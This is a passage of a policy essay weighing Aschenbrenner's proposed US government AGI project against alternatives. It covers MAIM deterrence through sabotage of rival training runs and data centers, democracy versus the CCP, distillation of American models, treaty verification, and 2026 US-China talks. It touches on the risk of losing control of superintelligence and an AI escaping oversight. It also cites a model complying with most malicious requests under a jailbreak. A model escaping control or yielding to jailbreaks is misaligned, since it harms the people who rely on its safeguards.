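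### Sabotage as a deterrent

The most developed alternative to The Project came in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They accept most of Aschenbrenner's view of the technology. They too think that an intelligence explosion is possible and that the winner might gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning power that a rival's nuclear weapons could not offset.

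The analysts object that the commission's plan works only if China does nothing. Satellites would easily spot a huge computing site in the desert, and China could attack it before it was finished. China would also have reason to attack, because it could be destroyed along with everyone else if America lost control of its superintelligence, and would depend on American goodwill to survive if America kept control. America would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

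Hendrycks and colleagues derive from this a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each side watches the other's AI projects. If one seems to be rushing to build superintelligence, the other starts with covert action, such as a cyberattack that spoils a training run, and can escalate to bombing the data center. Neither side makes the attempt because both know it would fail.

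"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the AI powers already deter one another from racing for dominance, because each can sabotage a rival's attempt, but that this deterrence has to be maintained. It recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to know that no such attempt is under way. Meanwhile, governments can compete by using AI in their economies and armed forces, and keep dangerous models and advanced chips away from terrorists.

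The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because MAIM is meant to deter attempts to build a weapon, not just its use. A nuclear attack would be unmistakable, but the attempts MAIM targets could look like ordinary commercial training from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and count setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" that have no neat technical solution.

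One of their historical examples also weakens their argument. They note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. But America did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A state may have strong reasons to strike first and still decide that the risk of war is worse.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats MAIM as a promising alternative to a race because it would slow both sides down. The paper also identifies three problems. The threats could lead to military escalation. Sabotage would probably only delay AI. And if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage by other covert means, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

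The last problem is that MAIM directly conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan and the Harris brothers' advice. Aschenbrenner and the brothers want data centers that China can't break into, but MAIM requires each side to remain able to disrupt the other's work without starting a war. The brothers also want any national project to include offensive operations against Chinese AI from the first day, using sabotage to keep America ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead use the threat of sabotage to keep both countries from trying for a monopoly.

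Aschenbrenner had already considered data centers as targets in 2024, both in his list of security measures and in his exchange with Patel about a cyberattack on Chinese ones. But he saw the prospect of such attacks as a reason for the government to take charge and build a larger lead. The reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues, and of Katzke and Futerman, implies that a larger lead would give China more reason to strike.

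Keeping the labs private would not avoid the problem because, as the Harris brothers point out, China would be just as likely to sabotage a company close to superintelligence. MAIM is therefore an argument against any unilateral push for superintelligence, whether by a company or a government.

### The question of rightful command

When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." His answer compares two governments but does not explain why a government should command AGI instead of a company, or what would happen if neither could control it. The commission's plan to work through contracts also does not specify who would hold the model weights.

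The skeptics had less need to say who should command a superintelligence, because they did not expect one to exist. Lindsay quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI could overthrow the US government, but only as an example of alarming talk. The Hyperdimensional article raises the questions of who would lead a national project and who would choose between the labs' technical approaches, but treats them as practical problems for the commission to solve.

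Hendrycks and colleagues treat each state as a single actor, since a rival would fear an American superintelligence no matter which American controlled it. But someone must order the sabotage they propose. Bombing a foreign data center would be an act of war, and few people would let a company order that. Their strategy therefore supports Aschenbrenner's premise that elected governments should control military force, but it requires government control of the attacks on rival projects, not of domestic labs.

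## Is the choice really democracy against China?

Kuiken prefers American democracy to the Chinese government, and Aschenbrenner argues for the same preference at more length. He fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and he wants America and its allies to build it first because democracies can correct their mistakes. This argument compares two governments, while the legitimacy argument compares a government with a company, and a person can accept either one without the other. Aschenbrenner often treats them as one argument, which can make doubts about The Project sound like indifference to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

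### A dictatorship that never ends

Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had doubts about the system he led. Aschenbrenner told Patel that with superintelligence, nobody like Gorbachev would have risen to power, because AI would have detected the doubts first. An army of obedient robots would not have staged a coup either. Whatever the party called true could then remain the official truth for a very long time.

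Aschenbrenner's view of this draws partly on his family's history. His great-grandmother, born in 1934, grew up under the Nazis and then lived under East Germany's communists until she was almost 60. The secret police imprisoned one of her sons after he tried to cross the border on a motorcycle. Both regimes fell within her lifetime. Situational Awareness describes authoritarianism as by far the most common political system in history, and a footnote adds that most of it was monarchy. Many of those monarchies later became democracies, and he thinks superintelligence could rule out that kind of change.

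He gives several reasons to expect the worst from the CCP. It put a million Uyghurs in camps, crushed a free Hong Kong, censors text messages and talks openly of taking Taiwan by force. When a Chinese student joins a protest abroad, the police may call in the student's family at home. Yet he concedes that he does not know the party's intentions, and that it might leave other countries alone. The record is strong evidence of how the party would use superintelligence on the people it already rules, but weaker evidence that it plans to rule everyone else. He does not need to be certain of such a plan, because if the party did establish a permanent regime, nobody could undo it.

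His defense of democracy as a way of correcting errors is the best part of the case because it does not assume that Americans are wiser or kinder than Chinese people. A society that lets people argue, experiment and replace their leaders has a chance of finding its mistakes. One-party states can also change course, as China did when Mao Zedong's successors dropped much of his economic policy, but that happened only after Mao died. A ruler with superintelligence might be able to choose only successors who would change nothing.

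The same defense could stop applying to America. If a democracy deserves to lead because it can correct itself, it deserves to lead only as long as its AI program leaves that ability intact.

In May 2026, the frontier lab Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper that frames the choice the same way. Anthropic argues that dictators have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that limit. It wants democracies to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China by 2028, and says elected governments should be responsible for shaping AI's rules.

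But Anthropic does not ask those governments to take over the labs. It recommends tighter controls on chips, action against Chinese companies that copy American models, and more exports of American AI. All three would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, so it has a stake in how the danger is judged. Still, the paper shows that someone can fully accept the democracy-against-China view and leave superintelligence to private companies.

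Anthropic also warns that calling the competition a "race" can mislead, because the word implies a finish line after which one side has won for good. Aschenbrenner's case for emergency measures depends on there being a finish line. If there isn't one, the emergency has no obvious end, and a government that took over the labs until the danger passed might keep them indefinitely.

### The argument without China

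Aschenbrenner conceded to Patel that less government involvement would have been possible if AGI had arrived in 2005. We can therefore test how much of his case depends on China by considering a scenario with no close rival and everything else as he describes it, as in the table.

| Part of the case for The Project | If America had no close rival |
|---|---|
| A chief executive has no mandate to command superintelligence | Unchanged |
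| A chief executive could overthrow the government | Unchanged |
| Foreign spies could steal the weights | Weaker, though other hostile states would still try |
| Regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion | Much weaker, because developers could wait for the regulators |
| Someone must build superintelligence fast | Mostly gone |

The first two rows contain the legitimacy argument, and neither mentions China. Aschenbrenner's answer about 2005 implies that this argument alone does not require a government project. On the most charitable reading, he means that ordinary laws and inspectors could keep a chief executive from seizing power, given enough time. He told Patel he wished a more deliberative form of regulation were possible. On this reading, China matters to the argument because it creates the time pressure that rules out milder remedies and leaves only The Project.

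Other dictatorships could create some of the same pressure. Aschenbrenner named Russia, Iran and North Korea, and he opposed plans to build large data centers in the Persian Gulf. If Gulf rulers seized a quarter of the world's AI computing power, he said, America would have only three times as much, and they could still run tens of millions of automated scientists. Guards, export rules and a decision to build at home would deal with most of that pressure, and none of these measures requires merging the labs.

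The concession also means that the right amount of government control depends on facts about China that change from year to year. The case for The Project gets weaker if China is far behind, if the two countries reach an agreement that works, or even if The Project succeeds. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years, which would put America in something like its position in 2005. He expects companies to take over the civilian uses of superintelligence after an initial tense period, but he would leave military uses such as robot armies to the government alone.

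### Four objections to an American project

Patel said that America wants to beat China so that a top-down authoritarian system does not win. If that means putting humanity's most important technology under a top-down government, he asked, "what's the point?" Later he compared the plan to Britain's part in the Second World War. Britain went to war to protect Poland, but when the war ended, the Soviet Union controlled Poland and half of Europe. A race to save the free world might similarly end with "an American AI Leviathan".

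Aschenbrenner replied that the private alternative would concentrate power just as much, in two or three companies instead of one government, and that democracy ought to shape the technology. He could have used Patel's own example to show that democracies have centralized power in an emergency and given it back. Britain suspended general elections during the war, directed workers into jobs and censored the news, yet voters removed Winston Churchill in July 1945, before the war with Japan was over. But at that time governments still needed millions of citizens to work and fight, and a government with superintelligence might not need them.

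Another objection is that people who favor an American superintelligence rarely argue for it. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by a citizen of neither country, asked whether anyone had ever justified the assumption. Several people answered that America has elections, courts and a free press, so the world would be more likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions. They also said that its president can change every four years, and that it has many more organizations that study the risks of superintelligence, as well as employees who have resigned from labs in protest.

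According to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The paper also cites US government tests in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

These are good reasons for a foreigner to prefer that superintelligence be built in America. But most of them describe American AI as it is now, with competing companies, outside testers and researchers who can quit and talk to reporters. Aschenbrenner would move the researchers to a secure site and put them under constant monitoring. The replies therefore support the American labs better than they support The Project.

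One commenter also replied that the more realistic choice is between China getting AGI 6 to 12 months after America and getting it 3 to 6 months after, since nobody gets to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. China ends up with AGI in both cases, so American policy matters less than the slogan suggests.

*China won't win the AI race* (2026) makes a case for the other side on the danger of losing control, suggesting that a party obsessed with keeping power has a strong motive to stop any AI that might escape its control. Its writer thinks the party plans to place officials in AI companies to watch for such an AI, if it has not already done so. But the writer admits that officials in such systems often hide bad news, and cites the Chernobyl nuclear accident as a warning. A government that wants to know about a danger may still not hear of it, because it has taught people not to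 report it.

The objection about votes is harder to answer, because most of the world could not vote for the president in command of The Project. Aschenbrenner's plan for everyone else is a bargain in which America, once it is clearly going to win, offers China and other rivals a share of the peaceful benefits and promises not to interfere in their affairs. He told Patel that this would be a new world order led by America and by democracies, which "respects China and lets them do what they want".

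Aschenbrenner can fairly say that foreigners would have no vote in a Chinese-led order either, and that allies would have some influence over an American one. But if America promises not to interfere in China, as his bargain proposes, the CCP will go on ruling 1.4 billion people, now with some of the benefits of superintelligence. Those benefits might include the surveillance and lie detection that he thinks would make a dictatorship permanent. His plan might therefore make dictatorship permanent in China while protecting the rest of the world from it. He may think this is necessary to avoid a war, and he may be right, but he is then promising much less than the survival of freedom.

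The last objection is about the word "democracy". A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* wrote that people imagine democracy would control an American AGI, when "whoever is in power at that specific point" would. Patel and the researchers at Forethought describe the same danger of abuse by a president. The commenter adds that calling a country a democracy tells us little about a classified program inside it. Voters can correct a mistake only if they hear about it. If The Project's failures were secret, an election during the intelligence explosion would give the winner a mandate to command a program that voters had been unable to judge.

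### Was China racing to build AGI?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American labs. He did not claim that China was already racing, but he expected the CCP to make an extraordinary effort "if and when" it woke up to AGI, building more power stations than America and stealing the algorithms. Helberg, by contrast, told Reuters that China was already racing, and American companies had been saying so for years. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". An official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

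China's published policy gives little support to the claim. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for AI, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has not centralized the country's computing power, which a serious national AGI project would need to do. Its main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity, so Chinese planners seem to see AI more as Aschenbrenner's critics do than as he does.

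Investment figures support the same conclusion. *China won't win the AI race* puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China. The highest estimate it cites for Chinese government funding is $56 billion. Together, the two Chinese figures are less than a quarter of the American one. China also turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, apparently to protect its own chip industry. It would probably have taken them if it thought the next two years would decide its survival. Its government has also publicized court rulings that protect workers whom AI might replace.

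This evidence does not rule out a secret program, which would not appear in a five-year plan, although its data centers would be hard to hide. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also all said they want to build AGI. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes Xi Jinping urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. China is certainly competing, but the evidence suggests that it has been competing mainly to use AI and to be independent of American suppliers.

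China's models have still come close to the frontier. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American systems were at least several months ahead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two or three months, down from 12–14 months. Anthropic wants stricter chip controls and *Misdiagnosing* doubts that such controls work, so each source has a reason to interpret the evidence to support its position. On either estimate, the American lead is far short of the two years that Aschenbrenner's safety plan needs.

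China can be close behind without its government trying to win a race to AGI. If Chinese companies stay a few months behind, they will reach AGI a few months after America whatever Beijing intends, and Aschenbrenner is right to worry about the short gap. But if Beijing has not yet committed itself to a race, the two countries may still have time to agree not to have one, though an American crash program would make an agreement less likely.

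Aschenbrenner's forecast about chips has held up less well than his forecast about competition. He thought China had a very reasonable chance of making good AI chips on a large scale within a few years, using its existing factories. According to a forecast cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs have made up part of the difference by renting computers abroad and by smuggling. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

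### Distillation instead of stolen weights

Chinese developers have also learned from American models through distillation, which Aschenbrenner did not emphasize. They train their own models on the American models' answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and finds that the practice has spread from universities into industry.

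In one example from the report, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started with only about 5,000 selected answers from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used a second OpenAI model to translate the answers, then trained a model made by Alibaba on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages, which improved it. A developer short of chips can reuse the answer to one expensive question to an American model many times. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), also from Reuters, found military researchers doing the same with outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

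American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The regulators called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

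The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains the narrower gap, and the public evidence does not settle the question. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The American view suits officials who want to show that export controls work, and the Chinese view suits companies that want credit for their own research.

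Distillation partly confirms Aschenbrenner's forecast, since he expected China to catch up by taking what American labs had made. But he expected spies to copy the weights, which would give China the whole model at once, while distillation passes on only selected skills. Anthropic says Chinese labs keep up through distillation and access to banned chips, and does not mention stolen weights. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a lab that had lost its weights might not disclose it.

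The difference between distilling a model and stealing its weights matters most when a lab builds an automated AI researcher, the moment Aschenbrenner fears most. A company can distill only a model that it can query. If an American lab kept its automated researcher for its own use, Chinese developers could not distill it, but stolen weights would still work. The Shanghai researchers also warned that too much distillation leaves developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The distillation dispute is therefore a reason to detect fake accounts and to be careful about what goes on sale, but it has little bearing on whether the government should run the labs.

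### Why Aschenbrenner expects a treaty to fail

If China has not committed to a race, the obvious alternative is an agreement not to have one. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because a treaty lasts only if neither side would gain by breaking it. He says America and the Soviet Union could go from roughly 60,000 nuclear weapons to roughly 10,000 because a country that secretly built 10,000 more would gain nothing, since each side could still destroy the other. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much more fragile, because the first country to build one could threaten everybody.

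He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case. Two countries that stopped just short of an intelligence explosion would each know that a secret three-month dash might win everything, and each would suspect the other of planning one. He adds that countries have struggled to keep even climate agreements, though he considers climate change a far easier problem.

The treaty deters cheating only if the other parties can notice and stop a cheater before it gets a decisive lead. If getting that lead takes three months, inspections twice a year are too infrequent. Monitors that raised an alarm within a week would leave more than two months for a response.

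Patel's reply was about *d* and *r*. He said that satellites can see large data centers and measure how much power they draw, and that a cruise missile could destroy one because the buildings can't move. Aschenbrenner answered that this would make the period even more dangerous, because a country that was behind would have a strong reason to strike first. That danger is real, and analysts of sabotage try to manage it, but it is a different problem from the one he started with. If data centers are so easy to find and destroy, a secret dash to superintelligence is harder than he says.

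His historical example has the same weakness. He told Patel that Germany destabilized Europe in the 1930s with a crash program to build an air force while its neighbors had disarmed. Other governments knew about that air force, which Hitler announced in 1935, and did not stop it. The failure was in *r*, so a firmer response might have helped, but better inspections would not have.

In *Contain and verify*, Steven Adler, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, argues that reaching powerful AI first would not be enough for America. If China later built an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command even a small percentage of the time, America would be in danger however good its own system was. A good outcome therefore requires both containment, meaning that China never reaches certain abilities, and what Adler calls verifiable yielding, meaning that America can confirm China has stopped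 trying. China has the same interests regarding America. Adler warns that methods for confirming that a country is not building AGI are "very understudied".

Aschenbrenner's own plan would also need verification. He would offer a defeated China a bargain that includes a limit on its computing power relative to America's, and someone would have to check that China complied. He told Patel that AIs could help enforce the limit. In *Winning arms races*, Gwern puts the same challenge to everyone who favors a race, asking what good it does to reach AGI first "and then stand by while they catch up". The Asia Society writers point out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Even the winner of a race will need verification, so the difficulty of verification cannot be a reason to prefer racing to a treaty.

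Aschenbrenner could answer that a lopsided deal is easier to keep. If China were two years behind, a three-month dash would not let it win, so *b* would be long and the inspectors would not need to be fast. That is true of Chinese cheating, but nobody could hold America to its side of the deal, and Chinese leaders would have to trust a promise from a country that could defeat them at any time. One commenter told Adler that China had no reason to agree to yield. Adler agreed that one alternative was for countries to give up building powerful AI alone and develop it only together.

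Other proposals try to make cheating slower or easier to detect. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher takes as a precedent the START treaties, in which the Americans and Soviets agreed on rules for nuclear arms that each side could check. Copies of a program are harder to count than missiles, so inspectors for an AI treaty would have to count chips and watch data centers instead.

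*US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty that would restrict AI only if models came too close to posing a global threat. Governments would find this easier to sign because it would require no sacrifice from them today. But it would stop both countries exactly where Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation to cheat is greatest. A treaty that stopped them much earlier would give inspectors more time to notice cheating, because a cheater would have more work left to do.

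### Diplomacy in late 2026

In April 2025, Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First* urged Trump to act as a peacemaker and make an AI deal with China. He and Xi took a small step toward one in September 2026, when they agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If Xi had any idea of what the term means in Washington when he accepted it, the Chinese leadership may be starting to take AGI seriously, as Aschenbrenner predicted, and doing so while talking with the Americans.

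The two met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The financial site BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

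The roles in Shenzhen do not fit the slogan well, since Trump, the democracy's leader, was the one who rejected common rules. That is weak evidence of Xi's good faith, because the country that is behind gains most from rules that slow the country ahead. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Washington had announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips days earlier, and that the dispute over them was unresolved when the two leaders parted.

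No report of these meetings mentions inspectors, limits on computing power or any other means of checking, so Aschenbrenner's doubts about a binding treaty still look reasonable. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also judges that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, but it does not conclude that America must race. It proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks at home for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two governments tell each other about their safety practices.

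Parallel safety work avoids the breakout problem because neither country has to trust the other and there is no agreement to break. It could make both countries less likely to lose control of an intelligence explosion, though it would not stop either from starting one. It could also give officials in Washington and Beijing some practice at checking what the other side tells them.
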